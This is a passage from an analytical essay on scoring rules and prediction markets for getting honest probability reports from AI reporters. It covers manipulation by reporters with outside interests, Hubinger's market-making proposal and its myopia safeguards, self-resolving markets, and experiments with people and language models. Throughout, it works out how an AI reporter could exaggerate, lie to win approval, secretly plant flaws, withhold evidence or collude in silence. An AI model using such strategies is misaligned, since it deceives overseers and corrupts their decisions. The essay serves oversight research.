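So far Alice has cared only about her score. An AI reporter may also care what the overseer does with the estimate, for example if its training rewarded it for getting its proposals approved. The score then acts as a price on lying. Suppose Alice reports only once and believes the probability of a flaw is 0.6. If she reports 0.8, she gives up on average

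D(0.6‖0.8) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.151 bits.

If approval is worth more to her than that, she will misreport. Smaller exaggerations lose her much less, only 0.008 bits if she reports 0.65. The overseer can increase these losses by scaling up all the payments, but it then pays more for honest reports too.

### An interest that everyone knows about

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, study a game in which Alice reports once and then Bob reports once, so neither can profit by waiting or bluffing inside the market. But Alice also receives an outside payoff that rises with Bob's final estimate, and Bob knows this. Their motivating example is a vaccine maker that takes part in a flu-season forecast that a health agency will use to decide how much vaccine to buy.

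The login and database code example illustrates the result. Suppose Alice would get more computing time to repair a risky program, and she values this at two bits times Bob's final estimate. If the login code is sound, her honest report is 0.3. If she reports 0.7 instead and Bob believes her, his final estimate will be 0.4 higher whatever he has found, so she gains 0.8 bits. She loses only 0.489 bits by lying, so Bob cannot trust a report of 0.7.

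Alice can win back Bob's trust by exaggerating. If the login code were sound, she would lose 0.8 bits by reporting 0.79, as much as she could gain from it. Bob can therefore take 0.79 as proof that the code is weak. When it is weak, Alice loses only 0.033 bits by reporting 0.79 instead of 0.7, because she already thinks a break-in is likely. In this equilibrium she reports 0.3 when the code is sound and 0.79 when it is weak, so Bob can tell what she found and the final estimate includes both findings. Bob gains the 0.033 bits by correcting her exaggeration. Chen and colleagues compare this to Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers take courses that less able workers would find too expensive.

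Whether such a report exists depends on how high a report Alice would make to convince Bob that the code is weak. She would go up to 0.79 with sound code and up to 0.98 with weak code. Bob can infer her signal in some equilibrium if and only if her limit with weak code is at least as high as her limit with sound code. This always holds for independent signals, because she then gains the same from being believed in both cases, while a high report hurts her less when her own estimate is high. Independence therefore helps the overseer here, although it makes reporters with several turns withhold their signals.

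The condition can fail with other signals. Suppose two tools almost always disagree, and a flaw is certain if both raise an alarm but very unlikely otherwise. If Alice's tool is silent, Bob's has almost certainly raised an alarm, so a false alarm from her would raise the final estimate from near 0 to 1. If her tool raises an alarm, Bob's is probably silent, and she gains almost nothing by convincing him. She therefore gains much more from being believed when she is lying than when she is honest, so no report can separate the two cases.

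Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for a false report grows without limit as the report approaches 1, so there is always some report a lying Alice would avoid. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty has a maximum, and a large enough outside interest exceeds it.

Even when there is an equilibrium in which Bob can read Alice's signal, there may be others in which he can't. One of these always exists if Alice would be tempted to falsely report 0.7, as she is here. The paper argues that the equilibria in which Bob can read the signal are more natural, because he should not suspect Alice of a lie that would lose her money whatever he believed. This argument rules out some of the uninformative equilibria, but not all.

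### An interest that Bob only suspects

Exaggerating at a loss to herself stops working as a way for Alice to earn Bob's trust if he is unsure whether she has an outside interest. Without one, she has no reason to accept that loss, so she reports 0.7 when the login code is weak. An Alice with a large interest and sound login code can then copy that report. Theorem 12 of the same paper shows that, if the interest is large enough to make this lie worthwhile, no equilibrium separates these two versions of Alice, however unlikely she is to have such an interest.

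The damage depends on how likely a reporter is to have this interest. If one reporter in ten has it, then in one equilibrium Bob gives a report of 0.7 a 91% chance of being true. When both parts of the code are weak, he ends at 0.86 instead of 0.9. When the login code is sound and Alice is lying, he ends 0.36 too high. Overseers of AI systems will usually face this uncertainty, though that is an inference from how rarely they know exactly which goals a model has learned in training.

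*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies the extreme case, a manipulator that has no signal, doesn't care about its score and only wants the final estimate to be as high as possible. If Bob knows that the first reporter is a manipulator, he ignores the report. If he doesn't suspect manipulation, the manipulator pretends to hold the strongest possible signal, and Bob believes it. If he is unsure, the manipulator randomises among the few strongest signals when choosing which one to pretend to hold.

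To see why, suppose Bob has no evidence of his own and the opening estimate is 0.5. An honest first reporter has a severe alarm 10% of the time and reports 0.95, has a moderate alarm 40% of the time and reports 0.8, and otherwise reports 0.17. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that the first reporter is a manipulator. If manipulators always claimed a severe alarm, most such claims would be false, and Bob would move the estimate down to 0.63. A manipulator would then do better by claiming a moderate alarm, which Bob would believe. In equilibrium, manipulators claim a severe alarm 42% of the time and a moderate one 58% of the time, and Bob ends at 0.72 after either claim. He does so even when an honest reporter has a severe alarm, so the possibility of a manipulator deprives the overseer of most of the information the stronger alarm could have provided.

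Huang and Shoham suggest limiting how far one report can move the estimate. The order of the reports also matters. In these models, the interested party speaks first, and Bob can discount what it says. If it spoke last, a manipulator would push the estimate as high as the rules allowed, and an Alice with the two-bit interest who believed 0.7 would report 0.86. The last report is therefore no longer guaranteed to be truthful, and an overseer that suspects one of its reporters should question that reporter early.

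### When a high report wins approval

Often the decision is whether to let the reporter itself act. An AI agent says how likely its plan is to succeed, and the overseer approves the plan if the number is high enough. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, model an agent that believes p, reports r and maximises

γ q(r) − β D(p, r).

Here q(r) is the chance of approval after a report of r, γ is what approval is worth to the agent, β is the weight the agent puts on accuracy, and D is again the expected score it loses by misreporting. The overseer chooses q but cannot change the scoring rule.

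Suppose a successful plan is worth 2 to the overseer, a failed one −3 and a refusal 0. The overseer then wants to approve plans with at least a 0.6 chance of success. If it approves any plan whose reported chance is at least 0.6, and approval is worth 0.151 bits to the agent (with β = 1), every agent who believes the chance is above about 0.37 will report at least 0.6.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that honest reports and good decisions are incompatible here, because any approval rule that responds to the report gives some agents a reason to distort it. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, an overseer that knew γ and β could usually work out the agent's belief from the report. But the overseer does best by refusing everyone below 0.6 and approving everyone above, which no linear rule can do. The rules that do so lead agents with different beliefs to send the same report, and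 no correction can then recover what each one believed.

The way out is to expect the exaggeration and raise the bar to match. The overseer should set it at the report r₀ where an agent on the borderline would pay exactly as much for the lie as approval is worth:

D(0.6‖r₀) = 0.151, which gives r₀ = 0.8.

An agent that believes 0.55 would lose 0.229 bits by reporting 0.8, so it reports truthfully and the overseer refuses. An agent that believes 0.65 would lose only 0.088 bits, so it reports 0.8 and gets approval. An agent that believes 0.9 reports 0.9. The overseer approves exactly the plans it would approve if it could see the agents' beliefs, without needing to know how common good plans are. Some reporters near the cutoff still exaggerate, as Zhou and colleagues found, but this no longer leads to wrong decisions.

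The bar can be gradual. In this example, the chance of approval could rise linearly from zero at 0.716 to one at 0.8. With any gentler slope, some agents just above 0.6 would stop short of certain approval, though the harm would be small at first because it grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

If approval is worth too much to the reporter, no approval threshold works. Under the quadratic rule, a reporter that assigns a plan a probability of 0.6 loses 0.16 points by reporting 1. If approval is worth 0.32 points, the overseer can still screen out every plan below 0.6 by approving reports of 1 half the time, but it then rejects half the good plans. The logarithmic rule avoids this problem because its penalty has no maximum.

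The overseer also has to know the ratio γ/β, which depends on how the agent was trained. If approval requires a report of 0.8, an agent that values approval at 0.2 bits instead of 0.151 wins it with any belief above 0.57. The solution also suits a single decision better than a sequence of reports. All agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 report 0.8, so the next reporter can't tell them apart, and Lovén and Tarkoma warn that inflated reports do harm when someone later combines them. Charging the agent exactly γ whenever it wins approval would restore honest reports, but they point out that an agent with no budget and a fixed reward can't pay.

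### Forecasts that choose between options

The scoring itself can give a reporter an interest in a decision it otherwise wouldn't care about. Suppose the overseer wants to choose the best of several options. Hanson proposed in 1999 running one market per option, taking the option with the best forecast and canceling the other markets. But reporters then earn nothing for what they know about the rejected options.

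Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current estimates of the chance of profit are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. Alice, who reports last and doesn't care which project the company builds, agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is 1/3. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the wind estimate. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse project, and she expects to earn a third of a bit for correcting the solar estimate (or 2/9 of a point under the paper's quadratic rule).

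Even a lone expert with no earlier estimate to correct can gain by lying if the overseer uses its forecasts to choose between options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which option X succeeds with probability 0.5 and option Y with probability 0.25. If the expert is honest, the overseer picks X, and the expert's expected score is −1 bit. If it understates X's chance as 0.2, the overseer picks Y, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.811 bits. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the overseer always picks the option with the best forecast, every scoring rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically can reward lying in this way.

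In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues fix the incentives by having the overseer choose at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the overseer divides the score by the probability it gave the option it chose. If it chooses the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, it multiplies any score on the less likely option by ten. The chance and the multiplier cancel out, so a reporter expects the same pay as if the overseer were sure to try both options. Alice then earns her third of a bit for correcting the solar estimate whatever the company is likely to build, and lying about wind only loses her money.

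The randomness is unavoidable, because if an option has no chance of being chosen, nothing a reporter says about it affects the reporter's score, and the strict incentive for honesty disappears. But the overseer must then sometimes take an option that every reporter expects to turn out badly, and the less often it does so, the larger the payments must be when it does. An option with one chance in a thousand needs a multiplier of 1,000, and as the chance approaches zero, the worst-case loss grows without limit. Someone choosing between energy projects might accept this, but an overseer deciding whether to release dangerous software probably would not.

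The repair also covers only one report at a time. It gives reporters the same incentives as a set of ordinary markets, so a reporter with several turns can still gain by waiting or bluffing when its signals are complements.

The overseer can also ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay it more the better the outcome is for the overseer. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations* shows that this works without randomising if the overseer wants to maximise expected value, and for some other preferences. But the overseer must be able to put a value on each outcome, and it doesn't receive an honest forecast for every option.

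### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's solution lets the overseer always take the best option, provided at least two predictors have the same information. Each predictor forecasts every option. The overseer takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option whose forecast is best. After the overseer acts, each predictor receives its own score on the chosen option minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero.

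In the example with X at 0.5 and Y at 0.25, two honest predictors each earn zero. Three kinds of lie are possible:

- If Alice alone understates X at 0.2, the overseer uses Bob's 0.5 and still picks X. Alice then loses 0.322 bits to Bob.
- If both understate X at 0.2, the overseer picks Y. Either of them can then switch to the truth about X, bring about the choice of X and win 0.322 bits.
- If Alice overstates Y at 0.6, the overseer picks Y, and an honest Bob wins 0.364 bits from her.

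Steering the overseer towards a more predictable option no longer helps, because it raises both predictors' scores equally. It can help under an ordinary market scoring rule, where the reporters' total reward depends on how bad the opening estimate was for the chosen option. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer picks the best option and all predictors are honest about it, and that no symmetric rule without the zero-sum property can guarantee this. Predictors have no strict incentive to be honest about the options not taken, although a rival may be able to exploit a very inaccurate forecast.

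Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the training reward them for influencing the choice. Networks trained with an ordinary score learned to steer the decision towards actions whose outcomes they could predict. They became more accurate on the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the simulated user's benefit levelled off. Zero-sum training prevented this and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

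The proof assumes that the predictors all know the same thing, but an overseer with several differently informed reporters can't assume this. The method still worked in one version of the experiment that made two predictions from the same network differ by randomly switching off parts of it, but this is very different from giving the predictors separate evidence. A zero-sum score also wouldn't cancel a reporter's interest in the decision itself. If Alice gained more than 0.364 bits from the choice of Y for some outside reason, she would still overstate it.

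### Reporters who can change the outcome

Sometimes a forecast changes what happens by itself. Hudson mentions inflation forecasts, which affect how people spend and therefore inflation itself. A proper score then rewards a reporter for making the outcome more predictable as well as for predicting it. The overseer can ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast, but this brings back the problem of choosing between options.

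The incentive is stronger if a reporter can act on the outcome directly. Suppose the estimate that a program has a flaw is 0.5, and Alice can edit the program. She earns one bit if she secretly removes any flaw and reports 0, or if she adds a flaw and reports 1. Chen and colleagues note in their paper on recommendations that Shi and colleagues designed scoring rules in 2009 that make only helpful actions worthwhile. In this example, a separate bonus for sound software would have this effect. The bonus doesn't depend on what Alice reports, so she still has the same reason to be accurate. If it is worth more than two bits, she earns less by adding a flaw than by leaving the program alone.

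Two reporters who both influence the outcome can also collude without any agreement. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market that opens at 0.5, in which Alice reports first and Bob second. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the market pays out on the average vote. If Alice expects Bob to take part, she may move the estimate to 0.8 and vote 1 regardless of her signal. Bob can then join her by moving the estimate to 1 and voting 1, or oppose her by moving it back to 0.5 and voting 0. Either choice earns him 0.322 bits. If she moved the estimate above 0.8, he would earn more by opposing her, so 0.8 is the highest she can go while keeping him on her side. If Bob joins her, Alice earns 0.678 bits, and together they collect the full bit that the overseer had set aside for information.

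Alice's report is then a fixed number, either 0.8 or 0.2, which shows only which signal she expects Bob to have. She reports her real expectation of the vote only if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market and vote honestly. Under the quadratic rule, if she thinks Bob's signal is 75% likely to be 1, he must be more than 95% likely to stay out. AI agents that forecast the success of a project while working on it together could face similar incentives, though this is an inference. The overseer might then learn nothing from their final estimate about what they knew beforehand, even if the estimate proves perfectly accurate.

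## What if the truth is never observed and the overseer's own belief sets the pay?

No later audit will show whether a research plan was wise or a policy argument was sound. For questions like these, several proposals reward a reporter for changing someone's belief, using that belief in place of the outcome. The risk is that the reporter can influence what determines its reward.

### Paying for every change of mind

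In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace imagines a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an informant with a lot of evidence. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is genuine, but the informant chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace proposes paying the informant every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. If the buyer were about to settle on an answer that the remaining evidence would overturn, the informant could earn another payment by showing that evidence. An informant who wants the most money therefore leaves the buyer with the answer that all the evidence supports.

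The overseer may still not see all the evidence. Suppose Alice has eight findings about a program. Five of them each double the odds of a flaw, and three each halve the odds. The overseer starts at even odds and treats the program as sound unless a flaw looks more likely than not. If Alice shows everything at once, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the overseer changes its mind once. If she alternates between the two kinds of finding, starting with one that points to a flaw, the overseer changes its mind seven times. She then has no reason to show the last finding, because it would not change the verdict. The overseer correctly concludes that there is probably a flaw, but puts the probability at 0.67 instead of 0.8.

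The informant also needs protection, because a buyer could privately accept the evidence and never admit to a change of mind. Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to act on their stated belief when the period ends, or to bet on it. The scheme can even cover questions about what someone ought to do, since the informant only has to know what would change the buyer's mind and doesn't have to share the buyer's values. For the same reason, the scheme can deliver only the answer that this buyer would draw from the evidence, so a buyer who reasons badly will pay for a bad answer.

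### Why small pieces can earn more

In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger (2020) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered Grace's idea but eventually found it untenable, because an informant who plans ahead would split its information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect more payments.

How much this matters depends on the payment formula. Suppose the overseer pays for the size of each change in its probability, instead of a fixed sum for each new verdict. The table compares three ways of moving that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 under three formulas. Under the first, the overseer pays the absolute change at each step. Under the second, it pays the relative entropy between each new belief and the one before it. The third is the logarithmic market scoring rule, with the overseer's final belief of 0.9 used in place of the unknown outcome.

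| Path of the overseer's belief | Absolute change | Relative entropy, in bits | Market score, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.287 | 0.531 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.799 | 0.531 |

Splitting one move into two smaller ones in the same direction gains nothing under any of these formulas, and under relative entropy it loses almost half the reward. The profit comes from reversals. Market scores telescope, so the total reward depends only on the end points and a reversal earns nothing overall.

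An informant can earn more by releasing evidence in small pieces, because the overseer's belief then has more chances to reverse direction. Suppose Alice has a long log that settles the question. If she hands it over whole, the overseer's belief moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and she earns 0.5 under the absolute formula. If she instead releases it in fragments that each move the belief up or down by 0.1, she earns more. An overseer that updates correctly cannot predict the direction of its next change, so its belief wanders until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 25 fragments on average, and Alice earns an average of 2.5. With fragments that move the belief by 0.01, it takes an average of 2,500 and she earns 25. Steps of size δ earn her 0.25/δ on average, which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so Christiano's objection rules out this formula if the informant can divide its evidence as finely as it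 likes.

The market score avoids that problem but still rewards persuasion. If Alice can make the overseer certain, its final belief is 1 and she earns a full bit, whether or not the program has a flaw. A confident false report scores badly when an audit determines the outcome, but when the overseer's final belief determines it, a confident false report that the overseer believes earns more than a cautious true one.

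### AI safety via market making

Hubinger turned a similar idea into a way to train AI systems. The proposal has two models and a human judge. One model, which we can call the predictor, forecasts what the judge will eventually believe. The other, the arguer, looks for something to say that will change the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and states the probability pₜ that the judge will finally assign to "yes".
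2. The arguer writes an argument intended to move the predictor as far as possible from pₜ, in either direction.
3. The training program adds the argument to the transcript and returns to the first step. It stops when the predictions stop changing, or after a set number of rounds.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Each model then receives a loss for every round, which training tries to make as small as possible:

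predictor's loss = −p* log₂ pₜ − (1 − p*) log₂(1 − pₜ)

arguer's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed and the judge's final belief in place of the truth. If the judge ends at 0.9, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit and a prediction of 0.9 has the lowest possible loss, 0.469 bits. A predictor that is unsure where the judge will end does best by stating the average of the final beliefs it considers possible. The arguer's loss is minus the absolute change from the table above, so larger changes are better. In the last round, the judge's own answer can serve as the next prediction.

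Alice's eight findings show how this should work. Early in training, the predictor takes every argument at face value. An arguer that optimizes only for the current round starts with all five findings that point to a flaw, because that selection moves the prediction furthest, from 0.5 to 0.97. In the next round, its best move is to present the three findings on the other side, which bring the prediction down to 0.8. All the evidence is then out after two rounds. After many such questions, the predictor should learn to state 0.8 immediately, and the arguer can no longer move it. The developers then discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which can forecast what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument, even though no one has to make those arguments.

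The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event they are betting on. If the price is p and the trader can change the event's probability to pₐ, each unit of money bet on the better side returns, on average, the larger of pₐ/p and (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p). At a price of 0.5, an action that raises the probability to 0.9 turns one unit into 1.8 on average. So a stable price suggests that no profitable action remains. In the AI version, the actions are arguments and the event is the judge's agreement.

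For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability to every answer the judge might write. The arguer's reward is the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one. As the table shows, this formula discourages approaching one conclusion in small steps, but it rewards going back and forth even more than the absolute change does.

### Why the arguer must be short-sighted

Hubinger warns that an arguer that plans ahead might "dole out information slowly in tiny bits" to earn more over the whole exchange. With the eight findings, an arguer that looks only at the current round earns 0.64 in total from a trusting predictor. One that plans ahead can earn 1.3 by disclosing one finding at a time, alternating between the two sides. If the exchange ends after two rounds, the first arguer has disclosed everything and the second has left the prediction at 0.5, where it began.

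Planning ahead also makes lying profitable. Hubinger's safeguard against lies lets the arguer in each round question a saved copy of the arguer from the round before and inspect its internal workings. Exposing a lie earns a large reward because it moves the prediction a long way, back to its earlier value. The predictor should eventually learn that lies get caught and stop responding to them. Until then, an arguer that plans ahead can move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 with a lie, then expose its own lie, and earn 0.4 for each move. Under a market scoring rule, by contrast, a bluffing Alice has to pay for the false move before she profits from correcting it.

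The remedy is per-step myopia, which means the arguer should care only about how far its current argument moves the prediction. Hubinger considers this requirement "more of a feature than a bug", since other alignment proposals also need some form of myopia. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. A debater has to plan across several turns to win, but it must not sacrifice one debate to gain an advantage in another. To enforce that limit, developers must find out how far ahead the model plans. Per-step myopia only requires them to find out whether it plans at all, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier.

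To enforce myopia, the judge would estimate, with the predictor's help, how likely each model is to be non-myopic, and training would add this estimate to the model's loss. Rewarding each step separately is a good start, but Hubinger acknowledges in the comments that it only removes an incentive to plan ahead and does not guarantee that the trained model won't. At the time, no one knew whether the extra checks would work.

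### Does the exchange settle on the truth?

Even a perfectly myopic arguer might not lead the predictor to the right answer. Commenters on Hubinger's post give several reasons for doubt, and the most technical is that training might not converge.

Suppose 100 coins are tossed and 60 land heads. Both models can see every coin, but the judge can look at only ten, one at a time, and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If the arguer shows coins at random, the judge will on average count six heads and add 45 for the unseen coins, for an estimate of 51. The predictor therefore does best by starting at 51, although it knows that the answer is 60. Each coin then moves its prediction by about half a head, so the arguer earns something in every round. If the arguer instead followed a predictable plan, such as always showing ten heads, the predictor would start at the judge's final estimate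 of 55 and the arguer would earn nothing. Training could therefore teach the arguer to be unpredictable.

Hubinger replied that an arguer that chooses its behaviour on these grounds is not myopic in the intended sense. It considers how its general policy has shaped the predictor's expectations, whereas a myopic arguer would treat the predictor as fixed and look for the best argument against it. The commenter answered that this was the part of the proposal most likely to break, because nobody had shown how to train a myopic arguer of this kind, and guessed that even unlimited training would not lead the predictor to the truth in the coin example. They disagree about what myopia means as much as about the mathematics. An arguer can ignore all its future rewards and still learn to be hard to predict, so removing planning within an exchange does not necessarily remove this problem.

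Another objection concerns how much a judge can check. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers together. In a debate, the judge can follow one disputed sum through smaller and smaller halves of the list, which takes about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the arguer may need about a thousand arguments. Hubinger proposed letting the arguer cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. If the predictor is right about each half, the judge only has to add two numbers, and the same reasoning applies to each half in turn. But the judge cannot verify the cited answers, and wrong answers can support each other. A commenter gave the example of a predictor that justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and vice versa. Summing a list avoids this circularity because a shorter list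 is always a simpler case, but most questions about policy or safety have no such obvious ordering.

The judge is also a weak point. An arguer might find an opening statement that pushes the judge to an extreme belief and persuades them not to read anything else. Later arguments would then change nothing, so the predictions would look stable. False arguments might also be more convincing than true ones, even to a judge who has heard every reply. Hubinger acknowledges this possibility and tentatively thinks market making would handle it better than debate, because market making is not limited to two positions.

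On hard questions, a predictor trained with a fixed number of rounds might report what the judge would think after that many rounds, even if that is far from a considered view. One commenter asks what the predictor would have done in 1690 if asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still haven't settled after centuries of discussion. Hubinger would train until the predictions converge, but could not say how the predictor would behave on questions that take much longer to converge than any in its training.

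### A trial with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version that used prompts instead of training and gave the same model both roles. One copy first answered a yes-or-no question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and the first copy answered again after seeing all the arguments so far. The exchange stopped when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten answers. There was no separate judge, so the researchers used each benchmark's correct answers to compare the first copy's final answer with its initial one.

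They tested sixteen models from three families on five question sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, Scruples contains real moral dilemmas from online forums, and two parts of the ETHICS benchmark cover justice and moral common sense. The table gives each family's average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
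|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 model-benchmark combinations and fell in 22. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, and the largest Llama model gained 17 on TruthfulQA. The two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues found the largest gains among mid-sized models, and suggest that small models cannot make good use of the arguments while large ones have less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

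It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from market making, because the main comparison is with a model's first answer, and a model might also do better if it had more time to reconsider. The stopping rule is also loose. Three answers of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6 count as agreement, although they fall on both sides of 0.5. If the arguer kept moving the answer between 0.3 and 0.7, the exchange would run to the limit, and the verdict would depend on whether the limit was odd or even.

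More importantly for withholding, the two copies had no private evidence to hold back, and no reward accumulated over the rounds. Gho and colleagues state that they assumed both participants would act in good faith and did not explore how well the method withstands deception, even though its instructions encourage the arguer to do whatever moves the answer most. The results therefore show that exchanging arguments can make some models more accurate, but they provide no evidence about the behaviour that worried Christiano and Hubinger.

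### Scoring reports against a later reporter

An overseer can also avoid relying on its own belief by using another reporter's estimate as the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose this in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Reporters speak in turn and see all the earlier reports, and after each report the market ends with some fixed probability. The last estimate, r*, then replaces the truth. A reporter that moved the estimate from q to r receives

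r* log₂(r/q) + (1 − r*) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

The last few reporters receive a fixed payment instead, because too little new information arrives after they have spoken.

The last reporter has seen everything the others disclosed and has evidence of its own, so its estimate is the best available substitute for the truth. If Alice reports honestly and expects the others to do the same, she expects the final estimate to equal her belief on average. Honesty therefore earns her as much as it would with an audit, which is 0.278 bits with the two scanners.

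Unlike an audit's result, the final estimate depends partly on what Alice said. Suppose her scanner has raised an alarm and she reports 0.2. Bob believes her, combines her report with his own reading and ends at 0.36 on average. She then loses only 0.040 bits, whereas she would have lost 0.922 under an audit. She still loses by lying because Bob's scanner will probably contradict her report, and each scanner after Bob's would bring the final estimate closer to the truth.

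Exaggeration is harder to prevent. If Bob took a report of 0.9 at face value, Alice would earn 0.478 bits from it, far more than from the truth. With seven later scanners instead of one, she would earn 0.267 bits, slightly less than from the truth. However many scanners followed, a small enough exaggeration would still earn her more than the truth. Exaggerating gains her nothing if Bob treats any report above 0.8 as 0.8, as he did when an audit determined her reward.

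A self-resolving market gives Alice a reason to be honest only if her signal helps predict what later reporters will find. This is true of conditionally independent signals but not of independent ones, such as those of the specialists who inspected the login and database code. If the login code is weak, Alice expects 0.119 bits from an honest report of 0.7. If she reports 0.3 instead, Bob's final estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, which averages 0.3, and she again expects 0.119 bits. Adding more specialists with independent findings would not help, because none of their findings could expose the lie. A self-resolving market therefore suits several fallible checks of the same fact much better than a division of work among specialists.

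Reporters can also settle on saying nothing. If everyone else leaves the estimate at 0.5 whatever they have found, the final estimate will be 0.5, and Alice would lose 0.322 bits by honestly moving it to 0.8. Silence is then an equilibrium even for the two scanners, whose owners would speak up immediately if an audit set their pay. Copies of one model may be especially likely to coordinate on such an equilibrium, though this is an inference. An overseer that can audit some questions could make silence less attractive by occasionally auditing one at random.

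## What do people and AI systems do when placed in such a market?

The theory predicts that reporters who take turns in a fixed order and understand their incentives will hold back until late if their signals are complements, and reveal everything on their first turn if their signals are substitutes. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with people and, more recently, with language models.

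### People in laboratory markets

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested market scoring rules in a laboratory and varied how they divided information among the traders. When the traders took turns in a fixed order, complementary information led to more delay, and the estimate approached the pooled answer more slowly. Both results match the theory.

The theory also seemed to predict more bluffing when information is complementary. Jian and Sami found no support for that prediction, though some traders may still have bluffed. The result fits the later finding of Gao and colleagues that traders who understand each other's incentives stay silent instead of lying.

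When people could trade whenever they liked instead of in a fixed order, the predictions about delay and bluffing failed, and the markets pooled information less accurately. Traders who stated probabilities directly did not do significantly better or worse than traders who bought and sold shares. An overseer that questions its reporters in a set order and asks for plain probabilities is therefore using the version that worked best with people.

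Even so, much of what people know doesn't reach the price. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, measured this in a large set of experimental markets where they knew exactly what each trader had learned. Prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Informed traders may have held back or traded too timidly, or others may have drawn the wrong conclusion from their trades. The study can't separate these causes because it measured only what reached the price.

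Other laboratory results are similarly mixed. Plott and Sunder showed in 1988 that markets could pool private information in some settings, but *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists many later experiments that used variants of their design and found substantial mispricing. It also cites a comparison across 261 real economic and political events, which found that prediction markets were more accurate than the average of people's separate forecasts. A market can evidently be useful even if its traders never disclose everything.

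### Three language models and three facts

The most direct test with AI systems is Galanis's experiment, in which three language models trade under a logarithmic market scoring rule. The question is always whether a company's profits will exceed a million. The answer depends on three facts, namely whether sales in countries A, B and C are high. Each fact is true with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The experiment has four versions, which Galanis calls structures:

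| Structure | The answer is yes if | Each trader knows | Facts that are true | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | one fact | A, B and C | yes |
| Medium | all three are true | one fact | A and B | no |
| Hard | all three are true | one fact | A, B and C | yes |
| Very hard | exactly two are true | two facts | A, B and C | no |

All the traders know the rules, and their combined information always determines the answer. The four questions are also separable, so theory predicts that the estimate would reach the truth if play were unlimited.

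The traders take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each gets one, two or three turns. The market opens at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each trader starts with £1,000, and at the scale Galanis chose, one bit is worth about £69. In half the set-ups, the traders can post public comments. On every turn a trader also writes a note that only it will see on its later turns, so it could leave itself a plan. Language models do not remember earlier calls, so a program repeats the rules, the trading history and the trader's notes each time. It also calculates how far trades of various sizes would move the price.

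In January 2026, Galanis ran 3,500 markets with eight models, ranging from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. The January markets ran in two waves, and the models read a summary of the first wave before trading in the second. In April, Galanis added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

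Half the markets used the myopic prompt and half used the strategic prompt, which also told traders to consider how a trade would later affect other traders' beliefs.

### Did the models have a reason to wait?

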